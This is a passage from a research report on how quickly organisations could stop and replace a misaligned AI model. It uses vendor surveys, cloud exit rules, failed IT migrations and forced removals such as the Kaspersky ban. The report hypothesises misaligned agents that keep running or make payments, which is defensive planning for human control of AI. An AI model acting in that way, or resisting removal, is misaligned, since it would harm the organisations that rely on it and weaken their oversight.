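The 89% and 42% figures can both be accurate, because a migration that takes three weeks instead of the planned one can disappoint the people involved and still finish within a month. Zapier published no durations for attempted migrations, so the survey cannot show that the predictions were wrong.

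Many executives in the survey were confident they could switch quickly despite a bad experience with migration. About 38% of all respondents had been through a failed or unexpectedly hard migration, but only 11% did not expect to manage a switch within four weeks. At least 27% must therefore have had a difficult migration and still believed they could switch in that time. Some may have had good reason, since Tursio's second migration was much faster than its first. Others may have been considering only the part of the work they see, such as signing a contract with a new vendor.

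IBM's *Limited Control and Rising Dependencies Leave Enterprises Exposed* (2026) reports that executives were less confident, with 71% expecting difficulty in switching their main AI vendor or model. IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,000 senior executives in 16 countries between February and April 2026. Their answers do not necessarily conflict with those in Zapier's survey, because a switch can be difficult and still take less than a month. The 71% figure does not show how long the executives expected a switch to take, so it is of little use for estimating how long a removal would take.

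IBM's question about outages is more informative. Of its respondents, 81% said losing a vendor for seven days would cause severe or critical disruption, even though they reported an average of six AI-related disruptions in the previous two years. Zapier's respondents gave similar answers about losing their main vendor overnight. Only 6% expected no interruption, and another 20% expected to lose efficiency but keep their core functions. The rest said at least one key function would stop working properly or that they relied on AI vendors for most or all of their operations.

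If a week without the vendor would be severely disruptive and a replacement takes several weeks of work, most companies would need a fallback they could use for longer than a week. An outage is only roughly comparable to removing one model, because it takes away all of a vendor's models at once. A company that removes one model could temporarily use another from the same provider, unless it suspected that one too.

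A company that uses several vendors may still lack a fallback. In IBM's survey, 73% described their organisation as intentionally multi-vendor, but the leading reasons were separate decisions by business units and the needs of different regions, each cited by 69%. If the sales department uses one provider and the legal department another, the company may have no tested replacement for either. In Zapier's survey, 42% had contingency plans for events such as price rises, contract changes and outages, though a plan for an outage might only involve waiting for the same model to come back.

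Zapier and IBM both benefit when companies worry about depending on a vendor. Flanigan repeatedly recommends Zapier's product as the way to keep models replaceable. In a press release, a Zapier engineer said the most successful companies keep the logic of their workflows separate from any one model. That may be good advice, but Zapier sells a product for doing it. IBM sells cloud services and consulting, and promotes what it calls AI sovereignty. Its release says in one place that organisations with the best control over their AI protect more than half of their operating profit from disruptions, and in another that they protect 55% more of it, which is a different claim. The simple percentages are more reliable, but each company still chose the questions and which answers to emphasise.

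### Whether companies know which models they use

A company has to know where it uses a model before it can remove it. In IBM's survey, 91% of respondents said they did not fully understand their organisation's dependencies across AI vendors, models and infrastructure. This may sound worse than it is, because few executives at a large company could truthfully claim to understand all of them fully.

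VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) covers 102 respondents from a separate survey in September. Among those who answered the question, 27% could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight, meaning the developer has published the weights for others to run. Most of those whose organisations ran open-weight models could not say whether any came from a Chinese laboratory.

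No provider can switch off a self-hosted copy, so if researchers warned that an open-weight model was misaligned, a company running it would have to hear the warning and realise that it applied to its systems. Respondents who didn't know the answer may have had colleagues who did, so the survey is better evidence of what the people who choose AI systems know than of what the company has on record. But those people would probably be among the first to receive the warning, and they would lose time finding the colleague who knew.

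Companies may also have to look for a model's agents in several places. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports that the median company runs three orchestration platforms, the software that coordinates agents and controls what each may do. An agent left running on one of them would extend the stop time for the whole organisation. Plumb also found that 21% of companies could not stop a runaway agent's spending in real time. Some of these companies might still be able to shut down a misaligned agent, but the figure suggests gaps in companies' controls over running agents. So does ISACA's finding that most professionals did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system.

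Even the official AI inventories of US federal agencies left out some uses of Claude, and many companies may have no inventory at all.

### How the answers compare with recorded changes

The optimistic predictions are fairly accurate for simple uses of AI. After the government banned Claude, the Treasury's engineers and the State Department's chatbot moved to other models within about a week. An executive thinking of a chat assistant could reasonably expect to replace it in two to five days, but that estimate would be far too short for a system like Maven.

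VentureBeat's results also match Tursio's account, in which the first migration took a couple of months and later ones took a couple of weeks. Amazon's figure of 60 person-days to adapt its product-listing prompts by hand fits with the 36% of swaps that took more than a month.

In Kim's study of open-source code, the median change to a prompt-only application added six lines, yet only 13% of VentureBeat's respondents called their swap almost effortless. Much of the difference probably comes from work that a commit does not record. A developer can change a model's name in a minute and then spend two weeks checking answers and adjusting prompts. A hobbyist might skip the checking, but the survey covered companies whose customers or employees would notice a bad answer.

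The late fixes that Kim found typically came one to three months after a shutdown, mostly because developers had not started the work, whereas VentureBeat asked companies about work they had done. A company that is slow to begin would therefore need time for both the delay and the work. A company that orders an immediate removal can avoid most of the delay, but it still has to do the work.

The 45% who reported worse performance or went back to their old model are harder to reconcile with the controlled experiments, in which keeping the same prompt usually lowered average accuracy by only a point or two. The survey had no common measure of performance, so a respondent may have counted a single important failure as a drop. Small losses also add up in applications that call a model many times for each answer. Both explanations are plausible, and they suggest that a good average score doesn't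 guarantee a smooth replacement.

None of the surveys gives much idea of how long the slowest removals take. The longest duration Marshall reports is "more than a month", which would include both a five-week project and the Pentagon's seven months.

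## Cloud switching costs and rules on exit

Customers have been trying to leave cloud providers for longer than they have been trying to leave AI suppliers. A cloud provider rents out computing power, storage and software over a network. The three largest, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, also sell access to AI models, and many organisations buy their models through cloud providers. Regulators have studied why so few customers leave, and some have set time limits for leaving or told companies to plan for an exit.

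### What keeps customers with a cloud provider

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in the final decision of its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that fewer than 1% of customers switch cloud provider each year. Many customers told the CMA that the costs of switching outweighed the benefits. The figure therefore shows how rarely customers choose to switch, but doesn't measure how long it would take a company to leave if it had to.

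One cost is the egress fee, which a provider charges for moving data out of its cloud. The CMA found that these fees most affect smaller customers and those that store a lot of data. Proprietary services are another obstacle. If a company keeps its records in a type of database that only one cloud offers, it has to convert the records and rewrite every program that uses them. Its staff may also know only one cloud well. Moving an application in stages may also slow it down, because data takes time to travel between the two clouds.

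Many customers have also promised to spend a minimum amount with their provider over several years, usually for a discount. The CMA decided that these agreements do not harm competition, because rival providers can profitably compete against them. A customer that leaves early may still have to pay the rest of what it promised.

A company that cannot interrupt its work also has to run the old and new systems together until it trusts the new one. If the old system costs £50,000 a month and the move takes six months, the overlap could cost up to £300,000. An organisation removing a misaligned model would avoid most of this cost but lose the safety the overlap provides.

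### What followed the British decision

The CMA's inquiry recommended investigations that could have led to binding requirements for AWS and Microsoft. In March 2026, the CMA announced that it would instead keep negotiating with both companies over their cloud services, and would formally investigate Microsoft's business software (*Actions on cloud and business software*, 2026).

AWS and Microsoft agreed to waive egress fees for UK customers for at least 180 days while they switch, even if they are leaving only one service. AWS had previously allowed 90 days and Microsoft 60. The CMA said the longer period would give customers time to complete complex migrations, which implies that some take more than three months. Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* points out that the steps are not formal undertakings to the regulator, although both companies said they would write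 the fee waivers into their UK contracts. The CMA said it did not yet know how much the changes would help, and planned to review them after six months.

The CMA also expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching "at least to a degree". This may not speed up switching much, since most changes in Kim's study of retired models came late even when they involved only a few lines of code.

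### How long companies think leaving would take

Woollacott (2026), in *Nine-in-ten businesses can't ditch their cloud provider*, reports that the hosting company Leaseweb surveyed businesses in the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. Only 11% said they could move business-critical work away from their largest provider within three weeks. Another 55% said it would take more than three months or was not currently possible. Dutch businesses gave the longest average estimate, 4.7 months.

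The article's title overstates the problem, because many of the nine in ten could leave given a few months. The 55% also combines companies that would need four months with companies that could not leave at all. Leaseweb competes with the large clouds and benefits when their customers feel trapped.

Other surveys by companies that compete with the large clouds have similar findings but are less precise. EconoTimes' *Akamai Survey Finds Half of Respondents Keep Workloads in Suboptimal Locations* reports that 79% of the 528 people Forrester surveyed for Akamai said moving a production workload takes "days or longer", which could mean anything from a weekend to a year. The British provider Civo surveyed 1,000 IT leaders, and Compare the Cloud's *Two-Thirds of UK IT Leaders Would Switch Cloud Provider to Regain Sovereignty* reports that only one in four UK firms believed it could fully leave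 a major US cloud.

These answers are far more pessimistic than those in Zapier's survey, where most respondents expected to be able to switch AI vendors within four weeks. Zapier's respondents may have been too optimistic, but part of the gap is probably real, because moving databases and applications is a bigger job than sending prompts to another model. The gap may narrow as companies build more of their work around AI. Woollacott reports that in the Leaseweb survey, 67% to 89% of business leaders, depending on the country, expected AI to make them more reliant on a small number of providers over the next three years.

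### The cloud exit of 37signals

The software company 37signals, which makes the project-management program Basecamp, published the dates and costs of its exit from the cloud. In October 2022 its co-owner David Heinemeier Hansson announced that the company would move its applications to its own servers. Its cloud bill that year was about $3.2 million, and the new servers cost about $700,000, less than three months of that bill. The last application left the cloud in June 2023, eight months after the announcement.

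The company's stored files took much longer to move. It left almost 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) with AWS because its storage contract ran until 2025, so it was still paying AWS more than two and a half years after deciding to leave. It then spent about $1.5 million on storage hardware to replace a service that cost about $1.3 million a year. AWS waived roughly $250,000 in egress fees.

37signals was unusually well placed to move off the cloud. It already had its own servers in rented data-centre space, its engineers knew how to run them, and its owners wanted to leave. A company without those advantages would probably take longer to move the same amount of software. But 37signals was trying to save money and could choose its own pace, so it had no reason to pay for a faster exit or to shut anything down before the replacement was ready.

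### Time limits in the EU Data Act

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) limits how long a cloud provider can delay a customer who wants to leave. Its switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025 and, according to DLA Piper (2025), also cover earlier contracts. Most providers of computing infrastructure and online software must comply. The rules probably cover a hosted model bought as a standard service, but the Act makes exceptions for services mostly custom-built for one customer and for temporary test versions.

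A provider can require at most two months' notice. It must then help the customer move and keep the service running during a transition period of up to 30 days. Deloitte Legal notes that the transition can last up to seven months in exceptional cases. The customer can also extend it once. After the transition, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data, according to the text of the Act reproduced by DATUREX, a data-protection consultancy.

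A company that gives notice on 1 March could therefore have to wait until 1 May for the transition to begin. The provider would normally have to complete its part by 31 May and keep the data available until 30 June. If the provider could justify a seven-month transition, the move might last until 1 December.

None of this delays stopping a model, since the company can stop sending requests on the first day, whatever notice it owes. The Act does not guarantee a quick restoration, because it limits only the provider's delays. The 55% of companies in Leaseweb's survey that would need more than three months to leave, or could not leave at all, would still have their own work to do.

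For a misaligned model, the retrieval period may matter more than the notice period. Checking the model's past work can take a year or more and requires its logs, which the provider may delete once the retrieval period ends, so staff should export them before closing the account. They may not be able to take everything, because the Act lets providers withhold data about the internal workings of their service if releasing it might reveal trade secrets. The weights of a model fine-tuned on the provider's computers could well fall under that exception.

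The Act is also phasing out switching charges. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *switching charge* that providers can charge only their direct costs until 11 January 2027 and nothing after that. They can still charge a proportionate penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

Lawmakers spent much of 2026 debating a European Commission proposal, made in November 2025, to exempt some contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025 from most of the switching duties. The exemptions would cover contracts for services mostly adapted to one customer and contracts with smaller providers (Simmons & Simmons, *Regulating Data*, 2026). Two committees of the European Parliament wanted to delete both exemptions, partly because a provider might relabel an ordinary product as custom-made. The original rules still apply, and industry groups did not expect Parliament to settle its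 position before early 2027. If the exemptions survive, a company with an older contract for a heavily customised AI system could lose its right to a quick exit.

### Exit plans at banks and insurers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since 17 January 2025. It requires them to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. They must identify alternatives and write, test and review a transition plan. Their contracts must also provide an adequate transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running. DORA does not set the length of that period, so each company and its supplier have to agree on it.

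The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, has had similar expectations since March 2022. It expects companies that outsource something important to prepare for both a planned exit, for example to save money, and a stressed exit, for example after a supplier collapses. For a stressed exit, it also tells them to consider temporary measures to keep essential services going, even if these would be unsuitable permanently.

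Removing a misaligned model is closer to a stressed exit than a planned one, even though the supplier is still in business. The customer has no time to negotiate and cannot rely on the old service while it builds a new one. A plan written for a supplier's collapse would therefore be more useful than one that assumes several months of cooperation. However, a bank that planned for the loss of its cloud provider might have arranged to run the same model on another cloud, which would not help if the model were misaligned.

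These rules also leave out a lot of AI use. A bank would probably need an exit plan for a model it depends on to detect fraud, but probably not for one that a team uses to draft emails. Hospitals and manufacturers are outside both sets of rules.

Supervisors do not appear to have published figures on how many companies have tested their plans, so it is hard to tell whether the plans would work. The nearest evidence is a survey of 155 managers in German-speaking countries by the consultancy Lünendonk & Hossenfelder, which covered companies in general. heise's *Cloud dependency* reports that 83% thought a cloud provider might realistically cut off their access to critical services, but only 57% had an exit strategy. The share that is ready to exit is probably lower than 57%, since a company can have a written strategy it has never tested.

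### Duties to withdraw a system under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws written for dangerous AI. Its main duties concern high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess people's credit. If the provider of such a system has reason to think it breaks the Act's requirements, the provider must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. An organisation using the system must suspend its use if the organisation has reason to think that normal use could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must also inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

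The Act sets no deadline in hours for the suspension. When a national authority orders a company to correct or withdraw a risky system, it can set a deadline of up to 15 working days. That maximum is much longer than the evening Anthropic needed to disable Fable 5.

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them. Loyens & Loeff's *Digital omnibus on AI agreement* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. A company that finds a misaligned recruitment model before December 2027 would therefore have to rely on its own judgement, its contract and other laws.

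The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that ChatGPT and Claude run on. Under these rules, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. The postponement of the high-risk duties does not change this. If the Commission did so, customers could lose the model as suddenly as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. The Act does not require most of those customers to have a fallback.

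### How closely a model resembles a cloud

Replacing a model usually involves moving much less data than leaving a cloud. A million requests to a model, at 2,000 words for each request and its answer, come to about 12 gigabytes of text. 37signals had more than 800,000 times as much to move. Egress fees would therefore hardly matter for most applications that only call a model, but they could matter for a company that also wanted to move the documents its model searches.

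Models are also easier to exchange than most cloud services, because they all take text and return text, whereas a database built for one cloud may have no close equivalent elsewhere. Switching even the State Department's chatbot took only about a week, so the eight months 37signals needed for its applications and the 4.7 months Dutch companies expected are poor forecasts for a simple program with a fixed prompt.

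Buying models through a cloud can make replacement even faster. A company that uses Claude through AWS can often replace a misaligned model without leaving AWS, by choosing another developer's model from the same catalogue, under the same contract and after much the same security review.

A company's cloud becomes a constraint when its catalogue has no suitable replacement model. Verint had to pass over its most accurate candidate because it lacked regional coverage, and a company that has promised to keep its customers' data in Europe cannot simply send it to a model in Virginia. If only another cloud sells the best replacement, the company may need a new contract and a new security review. It would still owe the first cloud any spending it had committed to, and would have to send data between the two clouds with every request. The CMA found that AI had so far played only a limited part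 in customers' choice of cloud, so many companies probably chose theirs without checking which models it offered.

Cloud exits are a better guide to the hardest cases, in which an organisation has built its agents on a provider's own platform. The platform may store the agents' memory, tools, access rights and schedules in formats that other platforms cannot read. If the organisation no longer trusts any of that provider's models, it has to rebuild these parts elsewhere, much as a departing cloud customer has to replace a proprietary database. Several months is a more reasonable estimate for that work than the few days one might expect if switching only meant changing a model name.

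## Legacy systems and failed migrations

Leaving a cloud provider can take months, but some organisations have spent decades failing to replace a system they no longer want. Britain's main database of criminal records, the Police National Computer, dates from 1974. Every front-line police force was still using it in 2023, according to the National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023). Engineers call such systems legacy systems. The UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025) applies the term to any system that its supplier no longer supports, that staff cannot update, that is no longer cost-effective or that carries more risk than the organisation accepts. Under this definition, even a fairly new system can be a legacy system.

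### Why organisations keep systems they want to replace

Old systems acquire users that nobody records. A payroll program might send a nightly file to the pensions office, where somebody has built a spreadsheet that depends on it. The payroll team may first hear of the spreadsheet when the file stops arriving. The UK review found that most public bodies had no comprehensive register of their legacy systems, and about 15% of the people it surveyed could not estimate how many their organisation had.

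Some of an organisation's rules may exist only in its code. Suppose a programmer added a line to a benefits system in 1988, after a court case, so that it paid one group of widows more. If the manual never mentioned the change, a team that rebuilt the system from the manual would underpay those widows. If the team read the old code, they would find the line but not the reason for it, so they could not tell whether it was a legal requirement or a mistake.

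The programmer who knew why a legacy system works as it does has probably left. In 2023 UK public bodies spent 55% of their digital budgets on contractors, consultants and outside service companies, and less than 20% on permanent staff. According to the review, temporary staff make it harder to retain knowledge of how systems work. Replacements are hard to hire, since half of the public sector's recruitment campaigns for digital jobs failed in 2024.

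The data may not fit the new system either. Clerks who had nowhere to record a customer's death may have typed it into the address field for 20 years. A new system would reject those addresses or, worse, send letters to them. Somebody has to find and correct these records before the move, and the work grows with every year the old system stays in use.

Some large UK bodies, including NHS England, spend 70% to 85% of their technology budgets on keeping existing systems going, compared with about 60% at the most digitally advanced companies. About half of the review's respondents said their organisation frequently moved money meant for fixing legacy systems to something else. The driver licensing agency, for instance, had to spend such money on changes to electric vehicle policy. Delaying these fixes is expensive because a legacy system often costs three to four times as much to maintain as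 a modern one.

Finally, managers fear causing an outage. If they replace an old system and the new one fails on the first morning, everyone will know whose decision it was, but if they leave the old one alone and it fails in five years, somebody else will probably be in charge. The review found that public-sector leaders get little reward for reducing this kind of risk.

### Progress in the United States and Britain

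In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 65 legacy systems and named the ten most in need of replacement. Three of the agencies responsible had no documented plan at the time, according to Brody's article *GAO*. By February 2025 agencies had finished three of the ten replacements, MeriTalk reports. At that rate, they would need another 13 years to finish the list. The seven remaining systems were between 23 and 59 years old, according to FedScoop. GAO also reviewed 16 purchases of critical systems, most meant to replace or modernise old ones, and found many at high risk of security problems, technical trouble or overspending.

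Legacy systems seem to be becoming more common in British central government, despite the £8 billion the Treasury committed to digital technology in 2021. They made up an estimated 28% of departments' systems in 2024, up from 26% in 2023. The increase is less certain than the 2024 share, because another passage of the review that gives these figures reports an increase *of* 26%, which would be far larger. In some police forces, the share is as high as 70%.

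These figures show that official concern is not enough to get a system replaced. GAO had publicly named the ten systems as the government's most urgent cases, and most were still running almost six years later. The figures are a poor measure of how long replacement takes, however, because nobody forced the agencies to finish.

### Why the average overrun is a poor guide to a deadline

Most IT projects finish near their budget, but a minority exceed it by a huge margin. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) collected data on 5,392 IT projects of all kinds that companies and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. The median ratio of actual to estimated cost, which they could calculate for 4,677 projects, was 1.0, so the typical project cost what its managers had planned. The mean was 1.8 because a few projects cost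 vastly more. The highest ratio was for a small software customisation that had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000.

*Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) reports that 495 projects, about 11% of the sample, cost more than double their estimate. Their costs followed a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. The fitted share of these projects that cost more than *x* times the estimate is (2 / *x*)^1.3. Under the fitted curve, about 41% of them cost more than four times the estimate, and 5% cost more than 20 times. A company that set aside twice its estimate would have had enough for 89% of the projects in the full sample, but it would have needed about 12 times the estimate to cover 99%.

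Schedule overruns also had a long tail, though a thinner one. In a subset of 962 projects, overruns followed a power law once they exceeded about 8% of the planned time. On the fitted curve, roughly a quarter of the projects beyond that point took more than twice as long as planned, and 5% took more than four times as long.

A long tail also means that the longer a late project has run, the longer it is likely to continue. On the same curve, a project planned for 10 months that is still unfinished after 20 has an even chance of lasting beyond month 27. If it is still unfinished at month 40, it has an even chance of lasting beyond month 54, so the median remaining time has doubled from 7 months to 14. Adding the average overrun to a plan would give most projects time they don't need and leave the worst ones far short. It would be more useful to base deadlines on the share of similar projects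 that finished by a given date.

The tail is probably worse than Flyvbjerg and colleagues found. They had no data on cancelled projects, and only 29 of the 367 companies they approached agreed to take part, most likely the better-run ones.

They suggest that dependencies between components cause the extreme overruns. To test this, they simulated a system of 300 components in which about half had no connections and one was connected to 75 others. In each of 5,000 runs, a random component went over budget and passed the same overrun to every component connected to it, which passed it on in turn. The total costs followed a power law similar to the real one. Because the simulation assumed that overruns don't shrink as they spread, it shows that dependencies could cause the extreme overruns, but not that they do. If this explanation is right, the number of things connected to an AI model predicts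 a slow removal better than the amount of code around it.

### TSB's migration in 2018

The British bank TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems, which its contract allowed until 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it to a new version of Sabadell's platform by the end of 2017. TSB adopted a plan for the move in March 2016, when the project was already several months behind. The plan set the move for 5 November 2017 and worked backwards from that date. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) records that TSB later admitted it had based the date on "very little information".

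In September 2017 TSB accepted that it would miss its migration date. Nine days later it announced that it would migrate in the first quarter of 2018, although it did not finish the new plan until late October. The project soon fell behind that plan as well.

TSB made up the time partly by compressing the tests. It had intended to run the different types largely one after another, so that each could build on the last. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), it instead ran them in parallel or changed what they covered, and finished the day before it decided to go ahead. The new platform had two data centres meant to share the work. TSB's IT staff agreed informally with SABIS, the Sabadell subsidiary building the platform, to test online banking under heavy load in only one of them. They considered this a technical matter and did not tell the board.

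TSB made the main move over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, transferring 1.3 billion records belonging to five million customers. Every balance arrived correctly, but some settings that should have been identical differed between the two data centres, and customers' online sessions failed. Up to 1.9 million people could not use online or mobile banking, according to Which?'s *TSB to pay out £115.8m to customers hit by IT crisis* (2018). Many telephoned or went to a branch instead, where other faults were already slowing the staff. The failure affected all 550 branches.

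Once the data had moved, it was largely impossible for TSB to return to the Lloyds system. In its rehearsals, TSB had assumed that staff would fix any incident within a few days, and its instructions covered only the first 48 hours. Some online problems eased within three days, but the bank did not return to normal until 10 December, 232 days after the move. It received 225,492 complaints and paid customers £32.7 million in redress, and the two regulators fined it £48.65 million. *TSB board "lacked common sense" before IT meltdown* (Lunn, 2019) puts the total cost at £330 million, while Tech Monitor gives £366 million. TSB's chief executive also lost the job, which may have discouraged managers elsewhere from replacing their old systems.

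According to Computer Weekly, Slaughter and May, the law firm TSB hired for an independent review, concluded that neither the platform nor SABIS had been ready. It also criticised the decision to move nearly everything in a single event, according to ITPro's *TSB's IT disaster pinned on 'big bang' approach to migration*. TSB (2019) disagreed with parts of the review. Its board pointed to nine successful rehearsals and transition events and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and said a key cause was the mismatch between the data centres. But the Financial Conduct Authority found that the test TSB had dropped would probably have revealed the mismatch, which weakens this defence. The pilot could not have shown how the platform would cope with millions of customers.

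TSB's migration took three years, from the commitment to move in December 2015 to the return of normal service in December 2018. TSB had no need to hurry, since it could have stayed on a working system for another six years. An organisation with a misaligned model needs to stop the model quickly, but it doesn't need to replace it quickly if it has a fallback. Without one, it may rush the replacement and skip the tests, as TSB did.

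### Birmingham's finance system

Birmingham City Council announced in 2018 that it would replace its old SAP finance system with one from Oracle. It planned to have finance, payroll, personnel and purchasing running on the new system by February 2021 for £19 million, including £1 million for anything unexpected, according to The Stack's *From SAP to Oracle to £125m in unplanned cash burn*. The council switched over in April 2022, 14 months late, and the system did not work properly. Its auditors, Grant Thornton, found that the council would have no functioning finance system until at least 2026, Computer Weekly reports.

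Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026) puts the cost at £128.1 million, or 6.4 times the plan. Adding The Stack's headline figure of £125 million in unplanned spending to the original £19 million would give a total of about £144 million. Even the lower figure is extreme, since only about one project in 40 goes over its budget by that much on the curve that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted.

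Unlike TSB, Birmingham had plenty of visible warnings. The council went ahead when many parts of the project were incomplete. At a council committee meeting reported by Computer Weekly, one of the auditors blamed "optimism bias". The auditors also described a culture in which staff felt that bad news was unwelcome, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Auditors highlight poor oversight and reporting at city council*. The Birmingham City Council Commissioners, appointed by the government to oversee the council, called the repair programme stable but fragile in their second report. They expected a relaunch in April 2026, four years after the first attempt.

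A company replacing an AI model could fail in a similar way if managers have promised a date and nobody wants to report that the new model performs badly. The damage would usually be smaller, because few companies run their accounts, payroll and purchasing through one model.

### How much AI tools shorten the work

AI coding tools should help with some of these problems. They can read old code and list its rules, write programs to convert data, and compare the settings of two data centres line by line. So far, measurements from model replacements suggest large savings on particular tasks but much smaller savings overall.

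Amazon's automated method for adapting prompts replaced an estimated 60 person-days of manual work with two days of human oversight. But most migrations in Kim's study were late, even though AI assistants helped write many of the changes. Most companies in VentureBeat's survey that had swapped a model needed weeks of engineering to do so.

These results are consistent with each other if writing code is a small part of the job. Suppose a migration takes ten months and programmers spend two of them writing code. A tool that lets them write it five times faster saves 1.6 months, and the project still takes more than eight. The tool could save more time on an old payroll system with millions of lines of code, but that system would also need more testing. AI tools also could not have fixed the management problems at TSB, where the board did not ask about the missing test, or at Birmingham, where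 managers did not welcome bad news.

An organisation removing a misaligned model has to be careful about which AI coding assistant it uses for the removal. If the assistant runs on the same model, the organisation is relying on a model it has reason to distrust.

### When an AI integration becomes a legacy system

TSB and Birmingham are poor guides to how long it takes to remove most AI models today, and three years would be far too long an estimate for a simple application. Most AI integrations are only a few years old, and many consist of a prompt and a little code. The model seldom holds the organisation's official records, so there is less data to convert. Many organisations also still employ people who did the work before the model arrived, though they may be losing practice.

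AI integrations accumulate dependencies in the same ways as older software. Each time a model makes a mistake, somebody adds a sentence to the prompt, and after two years the prompt may contain dozens of exceptions that appear in no policy document. Other teams start using the model's output without telling anyone, and the person who wrote the prompt moves to another company.

In one respect, a model is harder to replace than old code. Programmers can read the rules in a 1988 program, but an organisation may depend on model behaviour that nobody asked for or wrote down. For example, staff may come to rely on a model always mentioning a customer's previous complaint first. This behaviour comes from the model's weights, so no one can find it by reading the prompt, and staff may notice it only when a new model behaves differently.

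The causes that keep old systems in place each have a recognisable sign in an AI integration.

| Cause in older systems | Sign in an AI integration |
|---|---|
| Unrecorded dependencies | Other teams' programs use the model's output, and nobody has a list of them |
| Rules that exist only in code | The prompt contains exceptions that no policy document explains |
| Departed experts | Nobody on the staff knows why the prompt has its oddest lines |
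| Data that will not convert | The agent keeps case notes that only its own platform can read |
| Budgets that favour upkeep | The team regularly repairs the prompt but has never tested a second model |
| Fear of an outage | Managers put off even small version upgrades until the provider forces them |

One of these signs alone is common and not very alarming. Many of the Datadog customers that kept using GPT-4o, for example, could probably have replaced it in a few weeks. Several signs together are more serious, especially if they include unrecorded dependencies, because the organisation then cannot estimate the work. A manager can check by asking the team to list, within a day, everything that would stop working if the model disappeared. If the team can't, the manager should not trust any removal date it offers.

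## Removing technology known to be dangerous

TSB and Birmingham replaced systems that still worked, so they could choose their own dates. Other organisations have had to remove a product because a government or the product's maker considered it dangerous. Their situation is closer to that of an organisation with a misaligned model, though few finished quickly.

### Kaspersky software in the US government

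On 13 September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. Antivirus software can read almost any file on a computer, and the department feared that Russian intelligence would exploit that access. In *Implementation of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Binding Operational Directive*, Manfra (2017) called the choice of an antivirus product a decision "ultimately based in trust". Kaspersky denied the accusations, and no conclusive public evidence showed that Russia had used the software in this way. An organisation may likewise have to remove an AI agent with broad access to its files before anyone has proved that the agent did harm.

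The order, published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as *BOD 17-01*, gave agencies 30 days to find the software and 60 days to write a removal plan. They had to begin removing it at 90 days and then report every 30 days until they finished, but the order set no deadline for finishing. The department allowed part of the 90 days for Kaspersky to respond before removal began. An agency that followed the timetable exactly would have run software it distrusted for three months, which would be far too long for a misaligned agent that can make payments.

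Nextgov's *DHS finds Kaspersky software at 15 percent of agencies* (2017) reports that by mid-November 96 of the 102 agencies had complied with the first steps, and 15% had found the software. Nextgov's *Government Has Completed Phase Two of Kaspersky Ban* (2017) reports that two weeks later every agency had scanned its networks and drawn up a plan, and many had started removing the software early. By 9 April 2018, 208 days after the order, every agency had told the department that it either did not have the software or had acted to remove it. This is close to the 220 days the Pentagon took to remove Claude, although most agencies had no Kaspersky software to remove.

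The order covered only products sold under Kaspersky's name. Other companies had built Kaspersky's code into their own firewalls and routers, and in December 2017 Congress banned that code too, with a deadline of 1 October 2018. The Daily Beast's *U.S. Government Can’t Get Controversial Kaspersky Lab Software Off Its Networks* quotes an official who expected removing it to take "way longer than a year", partly because Congress had provided no money for new devices. Nobody had a reliable list of the affected products. Many federal contractors did not know they had the software, according to Nextgov's *Kaspersky is Off All Federal Networks but Remains on Contractor Systems* (2018).

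Outside researchers kept finding traces of the software. In 2019 a security company called Expanse detected it on government systems, while the department maintained that agencies had removed it (Forbes' *Kaspersky Software Lingers On Sensitive Government Systems 2 Years After U.S. Ban*). In July 2024 Bitsight's *The Impact of the Kaspersky Ban* reported that several federal agencies still appeared to use it. Bitsight, which rates organisations' security, looks for connections to Kaspersky's update servers. Some of those connections could come from researchers studying the servers, so the findings give strong reason to check an agency's network but do not prove that the agency broke the ban.

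In June 2024 the US government announced a much wider ban, which stopped Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software anywhere in the country from 29 September. *The Aftermath of the Kaspersky Ban*, by Umbelino and Olcott, reports that two months later only 58% of the US organisations that Bitsight had seen using the software in the spring appeared to have stopped. In Germany, where the government had only issued a warning, the figure was 69%. The US government had encouraged companies to find alternatives, but its ban applied mainly to the seller, so the software stayed installed unless a company removed it.

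Kaspersky itself replaced the software on some American customers' computers with UltraAV, without warning them. This was probably the fastest replacement of all, but it gave an unfamiliar program complete access to those computers. An AI provider that automatically sends a retired model's requests to a successor similarly chooses the replacement for its customers.

### Huawei equipment in the United States and Britain

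Replacing telephone network equipment is much slower, because engineers have to visit masts and exchanges. In 2020 the US Congress set up a programme to pay smaller telecoms companies to remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers. The law gave each company one year from its first payment to finish, as Industrial Cyber's *FCC’s Reimbursement Program shows progress in removing national security risks* explains. But Congress had provided only $1.9 billion of the $4.98 billion the approved projects needed.

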